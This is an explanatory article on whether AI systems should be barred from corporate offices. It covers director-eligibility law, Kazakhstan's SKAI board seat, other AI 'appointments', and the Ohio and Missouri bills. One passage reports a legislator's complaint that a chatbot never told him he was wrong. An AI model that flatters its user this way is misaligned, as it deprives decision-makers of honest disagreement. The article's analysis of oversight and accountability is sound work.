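# Should AI systems be barred from formal positions of authority in organizations?

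## What it means for an AI system to hold authority in an organization

A company acts through people in formal positions, namely directors (who sit on its board), officers (such as the chief executive) and managers. Whether an AI system should be able to hold one of these positions used to be a hypothetical question, but *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in 2025. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that other boards had also given a bot a seat and a vote, though this remains "very uncommon". Some lawmakers want to stop it. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager. Ohio House records show the bill in a committee that, according to *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026),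 held eight AI bills in November with little chance of passing this year. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator is proposing a law under which AI could not count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. Most boards face the milder question of which decisions should stay with humans. In a survey by Board Intelligence, a firm that sells AI software to boards, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing this.

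### How a company acts

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, including humans and companies. A company can own land, borrow money, make contracts and sue in its own name (core2learn's textbook chapter *Corporate Powers and Management*), but it cannot be imprisoned.

The law treats a company as a person, but a company cannot sign a contract or make a decision by itself. The law therefore needs further rules about whose acts count as the company's own. An AI system is in roughly the opposite position. It can draft a contract, negotiate the price and send the payment, but the law does not treat it as a person.

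*Functions And Powers Of Directors* pictures the usual corporate structure as a triangle with the shareholders at its base. The shareholders, who own the company but do not run it, choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and other officers, set policy and oversee the officers' work. In Delaware, a leading state for American incorporations, Delaware Code's *Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, and a majority vote at a meeting with enough directors present counts as the board's act. Officers get their titles and duties from the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or from a board resolution. They delegate authority to managers, who run a department, a shop or a project. In an American limited liability company, "manager" is also a more formal position that can carry powers much like a board's.

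An office is a formal position to which law or the organization's rules attach powers and duties, and it differs from a job. British guidance on *Employment status* classifies directors as office holders, whose rights and responsibilities differ from those of employees. A director who also does other work for the company may have a separate employment contract for that work.

### Title, legal power and practical control

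When people say that somebody is "in charge" of an organization, they may mean that the person has a title, legal power or practical control. Legal power is the ability to bind the organization, so that a contract or a resolution counts as the organization's own. Practical control is the ability to determine what the organization does, with or without an office. These differences hardly matter in a small firm whose only owner is also the director, because one person has all three, but they matter a great deal with AI systems, as four invented companies illustrate.

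A furniture maker names an AI system its "chief innovation officer" and puts a portrait of it on the website. The system has only a title. The board's resolution lists no duties, the system cannot sign, spend or hire, and nobody has to read its memos.

If a shipping firm with four human directors gave an AI system a fifth vote on its board, the system would hold a share of legal power wherever the law recognized that vote. Delaware law would not, because it requires directors to be natural persons. The system's practical control would depend on the other four directors, since its vote would decide a matter only if they split two against two.

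An AI system could run a bakery chain without holding a formal position in it. The system would order the flour, set prices, choose suppliers, schedule shifts and send sixty contracts a day to a human managing director, who would have the title and the legal power and would sign whatever needed a signature.

A property company uses an AI system only as an adviser. The system has no title, no vote and no access to the bank account. The seven human directors discuss each of its recommendations, and for three years they have adopted every one.

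In ordinary company law, people can often hold legal power without holding the matching title. Under the British rules on *Formalities of doing business under the law of England and Wales*, anyone acting under a company's authority, "express or implied", can make a contract for it, even if they are not a director. Some documents also need the company's seal, two authorised signatories, or a director signing before a witness. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* (2014) has a category of "registered person", who can bind the company as fully as the board can. The UK's *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) keeps the acts of a person acting as a director valid even if their appointment is later found to be defective. This rule is meant to protect outsiders, who cannot be expected to audit a company's paperwork before doing business with it.

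Software can commit a company too. American states have widely adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions, and in the version that West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* contains, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The bakery's AI system might therefore not need the director's signature for its flour orders at all. Ohio has the same rule, as the text on the legal database Trellis shows, and House Bill 469 as introduced would not amend it. If the bill passed, an AI system in Ohio could not be a purchasing manager, but it could still make the purchases. (The contract would bind the company that uses the software. The software is not a party to it.)

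Practical control is harder to see, because no register records it. The standard account comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions", and models how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. In the model, a superior and a subordinate are choosing a project, and each may or may not find out what the available projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she doesn't, she does better to approve the proposal than to guess, so the subordinate in effect decides.

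Let E be the probability that the superior is informed, e the probability that the subordinate is, B the profit from the superior's favourite project, and α the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving out what it costs her to investigate, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

In a made-up example, the property company's board investigates one decision in five itself (E = 0.2), the AI adviser is well informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and the adviser's preferred option is worth on average 90% of what the board's own would be (α = 0.9). The adviser's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions and the board's in 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The board gets about 85% of the best possible profit. If it refused to approve anything it had not investigated, and investigated no more than before, it would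 get 20%.

So a board can rubber-stamp proposals without being lazy or foolish. Approval is its best choice given how little it knows, but it still loses control. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that make this more likely, including overload, urgent decisions and oversight shared among several superiors. Several of these conditions apply to corporate boards in normal times. Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on what management shows them. Jørgensen, who works for Board Intelligence, expects AI to narrow the gap between what directors and management know by letting directors analyse more for themselves. In the model's terms, that would raise E, whereas an AI adviser that directors merely trust would leave E unchanged.

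Aghion and Tirole's model has limits here because they had human subordinates in mind, who favour projects that bring them perks or help their careers, and they take α as given. For an AI system, one has to measure α, which is how closely its recommendations match what a board would want if the board knew more.

It also follows that counting votes will not reveal who controls the property company, because the minutes of board meetings might be identical whether or not the directors are in control. Directors who have approved every recommendation because all of them were good are still in control if they study each one and would reject a bad one, but not if they could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

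People have long exploited the same gap between formal position and actual control. In *Being a company director*, Companies House, the British companies register, warns about recruiters who pay people to be named as directors of companies they know nothing about. The aim is to hide who really runs the company and leave the named director with the blame.

### Fiduciary duty, delegation and liability

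That blame is possible because office comes with duties. Lumen Learning's business-law textbook defines a fiduciary as someone whom others entrust with power to use for their benefit, and it applies this definition to directors. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that directors fit it because stockholders put up the money and bear the risk, while directors decide what happens to the money. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to use such power with care and loyalty. For directors, loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care means, roughly, finding out what they need to know and thinking before they decide.

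The British statute gives directors seven duties, including a duty to exercise independent judgment. It requires the care that a reasonably diligent person would take with the knowledge expected of someone in that job, plus any extra knowledge the director has. British law enforces this duty of care separately from the fiduciary duties, though people often speak of care and loyalty together. Directors don't have to guarantee success. Delaware's courts defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, a policy the state advertises as *The Delaware Way*.

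Delegation means giving someone else a task or power while remaining answerable for it. A director who hires an accountant, for example, is still legally responsible for the accounts. Delaware's code gives some protection to directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. In *The rise of AI board members*, Bana and Julka (2026) report that some scholars would have boards treat an AI system's output like such an expert's advice. Bana and Julka, who work on legal policy at the International Bar Association, distinguish decision support, which a board may take from software, from decision authority, which has to stay with human directors.

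Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, describes two Australian judgments that suggest how courts apply that line. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court did not object to directors using AI to get through their board papers, but said that technology cannot replace their judgment. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two directors who were also shareholders asked ChatGPT how to remove a third instead of taking legal advice. It cited a clause that the company's constitution did not contain. The judge found oppression, which in company law means unfair treatment of a shareholder, and held the two directors responsible. Neely concedes that this is thin evidence, and neither court held a board liable merely for using a tool that summarizes documents.

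Liability means having to answer in law for a breach or a harm. The British government's guide to *Running a limited company* says that a director can be fined, prosecuted or disqualified. Someone who fronts a fraudulent company risks a ban of up to 15 years and liability for a share of its debts. A company can pay damages from its own assets, but an AI system has no assets to pay with and no career to lose. An executive at a firm that administers board meetings told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law".

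According to Companies House, a British director's duties also bind people who act as directors without a formal appointment, and people who control a board without sitting on it. The statute calls the second group "shadow directors". A human whose instructions the property company's board habitually followed could be a shadow director, although ordinary professional advice is exempt. The AI adviser could not, because the rule applies only to persons.

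### The four main answers

A position-based restriction limits which offices an AI system may hold. The Ohio bill is an example, since it would bar AI systems from office outright. Others would admit them on conditions. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway 2026) reviews *Artificial Fiduciaries*, an article by the law professor Zhaoyi Li, who suggests that an AI agent could serve effectively in a human-like decision-making role in corporate governance. A decision-based restriction does not restrict titles but limits which decisions an AI system may make, or may make without human review. Human review here means examination by a person with power to change the result. A capability-based restriction applies once an AI system is capable enough, or can act independently enough, whatever its title.

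## Who may hold office under present law, and the AI systems given seats

Company law in many countries already keeps AI systems off boards by restricting who may be a director, although legislatures wrote the restriction out of concern about companies serving as directors of other companies. A creditor trying to find out who had ruined a firm would look up its director and find a second company, whose director might be a third. Legislatures therefore required some or all directors to be human.

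### Natural-person rules

The rules differ in how they do this, and the differences turn out to matter for AI.

| Statute | Operative words | Can another company be a director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, General Corporation Law, section 141(b) | "each of whom shall be a natural person" | No |
| UK, Companies Act 2006, section 155 | "at least one director who is a natural person" | Yes, alongside a human |
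| India, Companies Act 2013, section 149(1) | "consisting of individuals as directors" | No |
| South Africa, Companies Act 2008, section 69(7) | ineligible if the person "is a juristic person" | No |
| Germany, Stock Corporation Act, sections 76(3) and 100(1) | only a natural person with full legal capacity (translated) | No |

Delaware, India and Germany require every director to be human, which excludes AI systems without the need to define them. In German public companies, the rule covers both the management board, which runs the business, and the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board.

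The British rule looks looser because it lets a company with one human director fill its other seats with companies, but it still excludes AI systems. The Act treats a director as a "person" throughout, and an AI system is neither a natural nor a legal person. Parliament passed a stricter section in 2015 that would bar most corporate directors, but for years successive governments did not bring it into force. There is also a practical obstacle, because since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House through a process that relies on a face and a passport.

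South Africa's Companies Act bars juristic persons, meaning companies and other artificial legal persons, from serving as directors. An AI system is not a juristic person, so this exclusion does not cover it. Other provisions of the Act still keep AI systems out, because only a "person" can become a director, and only after delivering written consent to serve.

Some of these statutes exclude AI systems because they are not human, and others partly because they are not legal persons. If Britain made AI systems legal persons, they could probably serve on a British board alongside a human director, unless the stricter section was in force by then. They would still be ineligible in Delaware, even as legal persons. Some scholars would repeal the natural-person rules, but while those rules stand, legal personhood alone would not make an AI system eligible for most boards.

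### Officers and managers

Delaware's natural-person rule applies only to directors. Section 142 of the same statute, which covers officers, does not require them to be human. The furniture maker that named an AI system its "chief innovation officer" would not be breaking section 142.

Software given an officer's title would not necessarily be an officer in the full sense. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and software cannot owe a duty or pay damages for breaching one. A court would most likely disregard the title and look for the people who had set the system to work.

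Other countries also require some senior executives to be human. German law applies this requirement to the management board, which includes the chief executive. India's statute defines a "manager" as an individual who runs the whole, or substantially the whole, of a company's affairs under the board's supervision, so an AI system could not be such a manager. The definition does not cover a shop manager or a head of purchasing.

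The limited liability company (LLC) is the most permissive form. Delaware's LLC statute requires a manager to be a "person" but defines persons to include corporations, trusts and other LLCs, and companies commonly manage other companies. An AI system still doesn't qualify itself, but a company that takes its decisions from an AI system might, which raises the separate problem of companies with no human members.

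### Relying on AI and delegating to it

Since directors must be human, the practical question for most boards is how much of their work they can hand over to AI. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on its officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. A chatbot is none of these, since even an outside expert has to be a "person". On a literal reading, the section doesn't protect a director who relies on a chatbot's answer about whether an acquisition is fairly priced. It probably does protect a director who relies on the finance chief's report, even if the finance chief wrote it with the same chatbot, as long as nothing in the report should have raised suspicion. The argument that a chatbot's answer becomes one of the corporation's records once somebody saves it seems weak.

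Boards need to delegate to function, but their power to do so has similar limits. The standard British articles let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit. Delaware lets a board act through committees made up only of directors, and it reserves some steps for the full board, such as approving a merger agreement before the shareholders vote. These rules allow a company to use software to carry out a policy that the board has set, but they do not allow the board to make the software the decision-maker.

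Two older cases show how courts treat directors who delegate work and then fail to check it. After the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank, an English judge held in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999) that directors may delegate functions and trust the people they delegate to, but must keep supervising them. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Australian property group Centro had relied on management and the auditors when they approved accounts that classed roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The Federal Court held that they should have read the accounts themselves, with enough understanding to notice the error. The directors complained about the volume of their board papers, a problem that AI summaries now address, but a summary that left out the debt would presumably not have helped them.

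The board is also responsible for the choice of an AI system. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats decisions about why, when and how a company should deploy AI as central to directors' duty to act in the company's best interests, but concedes that this duty is "rarely enforced". A court would be unlikely to hold directors liable for buying a bad system after a sensible process.

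### How boards use AI in late 2026

Most of what boards do with AI falls well within these limits. According to Birchall, boards mostly use it to summarize board papers and tidy up minutes, and many do so without a formal policy. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings.

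Directors also have AI draft challenging questions for management. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. This seems sensible, since it gives the board an objection that no director has to defend as their own. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. This use deserves more suspicion than it has received. If three directors want a deal, three don't, and they agree beforehand to follow the AI system's answer, the system settles the matter without a seat or a vote, even though the minutes would record a human majority.

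The survey evidence is limited. The Board Intelligence poll covered more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, but the 49% figure counts boards that are reviewing the question, not boards that have adopted a policy. The firm's chief executive told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap", even though the firm sells AI software to boards. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, worries about groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them fully understand.

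### De facto and shadow directors

If a board did rely that heavily on an AI system, the law on unappointed directors might seem to apply. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. The UK's Companies Act covers such people by defining "director" to include "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Under section 251, a shadow director is a person on whose directions or instructions the board is "accustomed to act". India's statute goes a little further, because it can also hold liable a person whose non-professional "advice" the board is accustomed to follow.

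None of these rules covers the property company's AI adviser, because it is not a person, but they may cover the people behind it. Suppose the company's majority shareholder writes the adviser's instructions so that it always recommends renting from the shareholder's other business, and the board adopts every recommendation. A court could well find that the shareholder is a shadow director, because the board is accustomed to acting on the shareholder's wishes, even though they reach it through software.

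That finding would be much harder to make against the developer of a general-purpose model, who has never heard of the property company and has no wishes about its leases. In that case nobody is a shadow director, and responsibility stays with the seven humans who said yes. In these cases, the doctrine applies only if a person is using the AI system to direct the board.

### SKAI

Kazakhstan has made the most serious attempt to give an AI system a real seat. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, controls many of the country's largest oil, gas, uranium, railway and electricity companies. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*).

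On 25 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government removed Kanat Sharlapaev from the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, leaving six members, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (KASE, 2025). An AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), joined the board the next day. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), called it a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial matters.

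SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and the fund has loaded it with all the board's documents since 2008. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the government's account of SKAI's first meeting, says it can produce reasoned recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. The meeting reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025, and SKAI's recorded contribution was figures that a finance department could have supplied. They showed that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge, with the total for the year expected to far exceed the plan. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items", but the government's account gives no tally and mentions no disagreement.

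#### Member, but not independent director

There is good evidence that the fund counts SKAI as a board member. The fund's 2025 report lists it among eight board members, with a joining date of 26 September 2025. The board totals in stock exchange (KASE) notices also add up only if SKAI is included. After another director left in March 2026, six humans remained, but KASE reported seven members in an April notice. When a seventh human joined that month, KASE reported eight.

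The fund has changed how it describes SKAI, though. It originally notified the exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director, a category meant for people without ties to the company or its management. The 2025 report counts four independent directors, all human. The fund's online list of board members also labels those four as independent and calls SKAI just a member.

Dropping the "independent" label was wise, whatever the reason. SKAI runs on a computing cluster owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and people have to give it its papers and instructions. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that outsiders would never learn how those people phrase its prompts. A human director who got their job, information and instructions from the company would not count as independent either.

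In December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency". A system trained on seventeen years of the fund's board papers may learn the board's existing habits as the norm.

#### Whether Kazakh law allows it

Kazakh company law requires directors to be human. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, gives the fullest analysis in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quoting Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies: "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." According to Birchall, the country's financial regulator agrees and says the appointment breaches national law.

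In its defence, the fund relied on Article 8(1) of its own statute in a written reply to an association of minority shareholders. The article provides for a board of a chairperson and "members elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". The argument must be that this special rule displaces the general one, so the government may elect any member it likes, human or not.

Ospanov replies that Article 8(1) determines who elects the directors, but not who is eligible. The fund's statute has no eligibility rule of its own, and it applies general company law wherever it does not provide otherwise. The fund's reading might also let the government put a company on the board, which ordinary Kazakh company law does not allow. Ospanov's argument seems stronger, and the fund's own 2025 report states that its criteria for choosing directors follow the law on joint-stock companies.

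The position looks even stranger in a draft listing document that KTZ, the state railway owned by the fund, has filed in Hong Kong. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, on the Hong Kong exchange's website, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Another chapter, *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, says of the railway's own board that "Only individuals may serve". Both companies are subject to the same joint-stock company law.

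Kazakh boards can vote by absentee ballot, but the vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum, the minimum number of participants. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum. Article 54(1) forbids directors to delegate their functions, and if an employee filled in the ballot, that could look like delegation or like the employee voting.

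#### What the vote is worth

Suppose first that SKAI's vote is valid and that the board decides by simple majority. On a board of seven, its vote changes the result only when the other six members split three against three. If each of those six voted by tossing a coin, this would happen in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, or 31% of the time. On the board of eight, a motion needs five votes, so SKAI's vote is decisive only when exactly four of the seven humans are in favour. This would happen in 35 of 128 combinations, or 27% of the time, leaving aside any casting vote for the chairman. On paper, SKAI would have the same voting power as every other member.

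The same shareholder chose everyone on SKAI's board, and the prime minister chairs it, so the directors' votes are not independent like coin tosses. On a board that nearly always agrees, one vote almost never decides the outcome, whether it is SKAI's or another director's.

If SKAI's vote is invalid, which is more likely, a court could strike it out and leave the decision standing where the humans had a majority without it. Decisions are at risk when the vote was close or the meeting needed SKAI for a quorum. Ospanov still advises investors who deal with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. The board can issue bonds and buy or sell large stakes in other companies, so an annulment could be expensive.

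It is hard to see who would bring such a challenge. Under Article 58, a director can go to court over a decision that breached the required procedure, but only if that director missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can sue if an unlawful decision harms the shareholder or the company. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which appointed both SKAI and the directors. An AI system can therefore stay on the board for more than a year even if its appointment contradicts the statute and the regulator objects.

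Accountability is the other gap. Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* classes every board member as "an official" of the company. If SKAI is truly a member, one of the fund's officials cannot be meaningfully sued, fined or dismissed. In November 2026 the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had presented SKAI as a "quantum leap", on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The case is unproven, and nothing connects SKAI with it. But an investigator can ask Zhakupov what he knew and why he voted as he did, whereas an investigator looking into SKAI's votes would have to question whoever ran it.

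Tokayev has since appointed a new chief executive and ordered proposals for reforming the fund within a month. The government can end the pilot at any time, since it can remove board members as easily as it appoints them.

### VITAL, Aiden Insight and Diella

SKAI had a famous predecessor in VITAL, an algorithm that analysed data on life-science companies. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that VITAL had joined its board. Accounts of its role conflict. Fergana repeats the original claim that it could vote on investments alongside the other members, but Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later described it to the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* as a board member "with observer status", which normally means no vote.

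Kaminskiy's version fits the law better, because Hong Kong, like Britain, treats a director as a person. The human directors had also agreed not to make an investment that VITAL did not support. If they kept to that, VITAL could veto any investment, which is more power than a single vote. The veto depended on the human directors' agreement, which they could have dropped at any meeting.

International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, avoided the legal problem in 2024 by creating a non-voting board post of "AI Observer" for Aiden Insight, a system from the technology company G42. Aiden follows the discussion live, picks out themes and offers data and recommendations. Companies have long let investors or lenders send observers to board meetings on similar terms, and a rule that directors must be natural persons does not apply to them. Aiden may well influence its board more than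 SKAI does with its single vote, because a good, well-timed analysis can change several votes.

Albania's Diella is an example from government rather than company law. It began as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Under the constitution, Diella cannot literally be appointed a minister, because ministers must be eligible for election to parliament and only adult citizens are.

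The president's decree avoided the difficulty by giving Rama responsibility for the creation and functioning of a virtual AI minister called Diella, rather than appointing Diella to an office. Legally, then, Diella is something the prime minister runs, much like a new office or website, and Rama answers for what it does. The opposition Democratic Party called the arrangement unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used for Diella, took legal action over her likeness in early 2026, but that dispute is about image rights and its outcome would not change Diella's legal powers.

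None of the four appointments clearly transferred legal power to an AI system. Diella received a title, and Aiden Insight a place at board meetings. VITAL may have had real influence for a time, but only with the consent of the humans around it. SKAI is the only one whose owner still treats it as a voting member, though the better reading of Kazakh law is that its vote has no legal force. Existing law in the places compared here already largely keeps AI systems off boards, but the natural-person rules do not stop a deadlocked board from letting software decide, or directors from approving whatever it recommends.

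## The case for barring AI from office

Natural-person rules keep AI systems off most boards, though they were written because of an older worry about companies. Some American lawmakers want to exclude AI deliberately, and to extend the exclusion to officers and managers. The best-known attempt is Ohio's House Bill 469, which Republican state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025.

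### Ohio House Bill 469

The bill defines AI as any software or machine that can imitate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning, and that computes its outputs by any method, including from data or by fixed rules. It declares all such systems nonsentient, denies them personhood, and bars them from marrying or owning property.

The bill bars any AI system from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and it voids any purported appointment. It sets no fine for making such an appointment and assigns no agency to look for one. The furniture maker with the AI "chief innovation officer" would be breaking the law, but the only consequence would be the loss of a title that carried no powers.

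The bill doesn't define "manager" either. The word could mean the manager of a limited liability company or the person who runs a warehouse. "Similar role" is even vaguer. A non-voting observer like Aiden Insight probably isn't similar enough to a director, but a court would have to decide. The bill also doesn't settle whether decisions an AI "manager" has already made would stand.

The clauses on liability would probably matter more in practice. They hold the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for harm it causes. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects, but not for mere misuse by others. Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. The AI system cannot be liable, and labelling it "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone else's liability.

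The bill's drafting is loose in places. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates, deploys or operates a system, so a developer may be an owner. Strohacker (2025) noted in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a review for the legislature's research office, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

The Ohio House of Representatives' official page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. A year later, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) gave the same pessimistic forecast as Ford. The two-year session ends this month, and the bill will die unless lawmakers pass it first.

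### Missouri's versions

A 2025 Missouri bill with the same ban on AI in corporate leadership died that May, according to BillTrack50, and several successors followed in 2026. Of these, *Senate Bill No. 859*, by the Republican senator Mike Moon, is the closest to Ohio's text.

The two bills differ on when a parent company has to pay for harm done by a subsidiary's AI. Normally a company's owners are not liable for its debts, but courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay. Both bills list the same three circumstances: somebody deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled the AI decisions while hiding behind layers of companies. In Missouri's bill these are grounds on which a court may reach the parent. Ohio's bill protects the parent from veil-piercing claims under the new chapter unless the claimant proves one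 of them. (A further Ohio clause says that corporate protections must not serve to evade responsibility for direct harm, which makes it hard to know how much the parent's protection is worth.)

LegiList's *SB 859* shows no action on Moon's bill after a hearing on 4 March. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* shows that committee members endorsed a House version 10–0 and that nobody spoke against it at the hearing. The House version died when the session ended.

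Senate Bill 1012, which went furthest, began as a bill about AI in political advertising. Its sponsor, Republican senator Joe Nicola, added the personhood and office provisions in February. The Senate passed it by 20 votes to 10 on 6 May (Missouri Senate, *Journal of the Senate*, 2026). Six days later, the House Committee on Emerging Issues killed it unanimously, the Columbia Missourian reported.

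| Bill | Positions closed to AI systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | Officer, director, manager "or similar role" | No committee vote |
| Missouri SB 859 | Same as Ohio | Stalled after one hearing |
| Missouri HB 1746 and 1769, combined | Same as Ohio | Died after a 10–0 committee vote in favour |
| Missouri SB 1012, committee text | Same as Ohio, plus final authority over "matters requiring fiduciary judgment" | Senate replaced this text |
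| Missouri SB 1012, as the Senate passed it | Chief executive, director, owner or similar position with final authority, including in state agencies | House committee rejected it |

The ban on AI in office probably did not cause SB 1012's defeat, since the committee that rejected the bill had endorsed the House version, which had a broader ban. By May, SB 1012 also regulated companion chatbots, political advertisements and licensed professionals. The technology trade association NetChoice criticized the liability rules, the chatbot provisions and the timetable in its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), but did not mention the office ban. Moon voted against SB 1012 in the Senate, while the Democrats' floor leader voted for it.

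The federal government may also challenge these bills. In December 2025, President Trump set up a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports that Moon saw no conflict with his bill, while the Missouri Chamber of Commerce warned of costly litigation.

### The sponsors' reasons

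Claggett wants courts to be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". In the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he said that humans, unlike machines, are made in the image of God, and that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. He wants the law to distinguish humans from machines before AI is part of everything people do.

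Nicola's reason is similar to Claggett's, but without the theology. In Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*, he promised that Missouri law would not let anyone say "It's the machine's fault". Moon told a hearing that a chatbot he had been trying out never said he was wrong, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). That would be a serious fault in a director, whose job includes disagreeing.

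The concern about blame crosses party lines. Adrielle Camuel, who sponsored the Kentucky proposal that James reported, is a Democrat. But the sponsors have spoken publicly mostly about personhood and using AI as an excuse, and very little about boards or management. A few states, including Utah and Idaho, already deny AI systems personhood without separately banning them from office. Justifying such a ban requires reasons that the sponsors only partly give.

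### A human who can be punished

Deterrence is a better argument for requiring a human in office than compensation, because a customer injured by an AI-run company can already sue the company. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets could spend $150,000 on a safety measure that eliminates a 10% chance of an accident doing $10 million of harm. The measure prevents an expected $1 million of harm, so it is clearly worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $1 million in assets, so skipping the measure costs it only $100,000 on average, which is less than the measure's price.

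A human director who could also face prosecution or disqualification has a personal reason to buy the safety measure, which an AI director lacks unless its developers trained it to care about the harm or the law. They may well have, but the public must then rely on training that outsiders can't easily check. Ohio's clause on labels like "ethically trained" reflects the same distrust.

Punishment also depends on finding out what happened. A court can make a human director testify about what they knew and punish them for lying. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it faces no penalty if the explanation is false.

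The best argument for a ban is that somebody must be punishable for each important decision, but this doesn't support the whole of the Ohio bill because it doesn't require a human in every post. If SKAI votes alongside seven humans on the Kazakh fund's board, there are still seven people to punish, whereas there may be nobody at that level if an AI system is the sole chief executive. The argument better supports the Missouri Senate's narrower text, which covers the positions where final authority lies.

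### The legitimacy of an office

People defer to titles. An employee usually follows an instruction from the head of operations without asking whether that person is competent, and a supplier assumes that a purchasing manager is authorized to buy things. This saves time, and it works because an appointment normally means that somebody has vetted the appointee and can hold them to account. An AI system given such a title would receive the same trust before it had earned any.

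Two of the AI appointments so far illustrate the worry that a title can suggest qualities nobody has demonstrated. Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI as an "independent" member although it depended on the fund, and Albania's prime minister presented Diella as a cure for corruption in public tenders before it had handled any.

The case for a ban depends partly on whether people defer to an AI system because of its title. They might instead find an AI "vice-president" ridiculous. The case is stronger for public bodies, because citizens can't choose a different tax authority, and the Missouri Senate's version of the ban did cover state agencies. For private companies, it might be enough to require them to disclose that the "manager" is software.

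### A rule that is easy to check

A ban on AI directors is easier to enforce than a law requiring "meaningful" human review of an AI system's decisions. An inspector can enforce the ban by reading the list of directors. Under the review law, the inspector would have to find out whether the reviewer had read the file, understood it and had enough time and power to change the result. A ban would sometimes exclude a good AI system and admit a bad human, but legislators accept errors of that kind whenever they set a minimum age for voting or driving.

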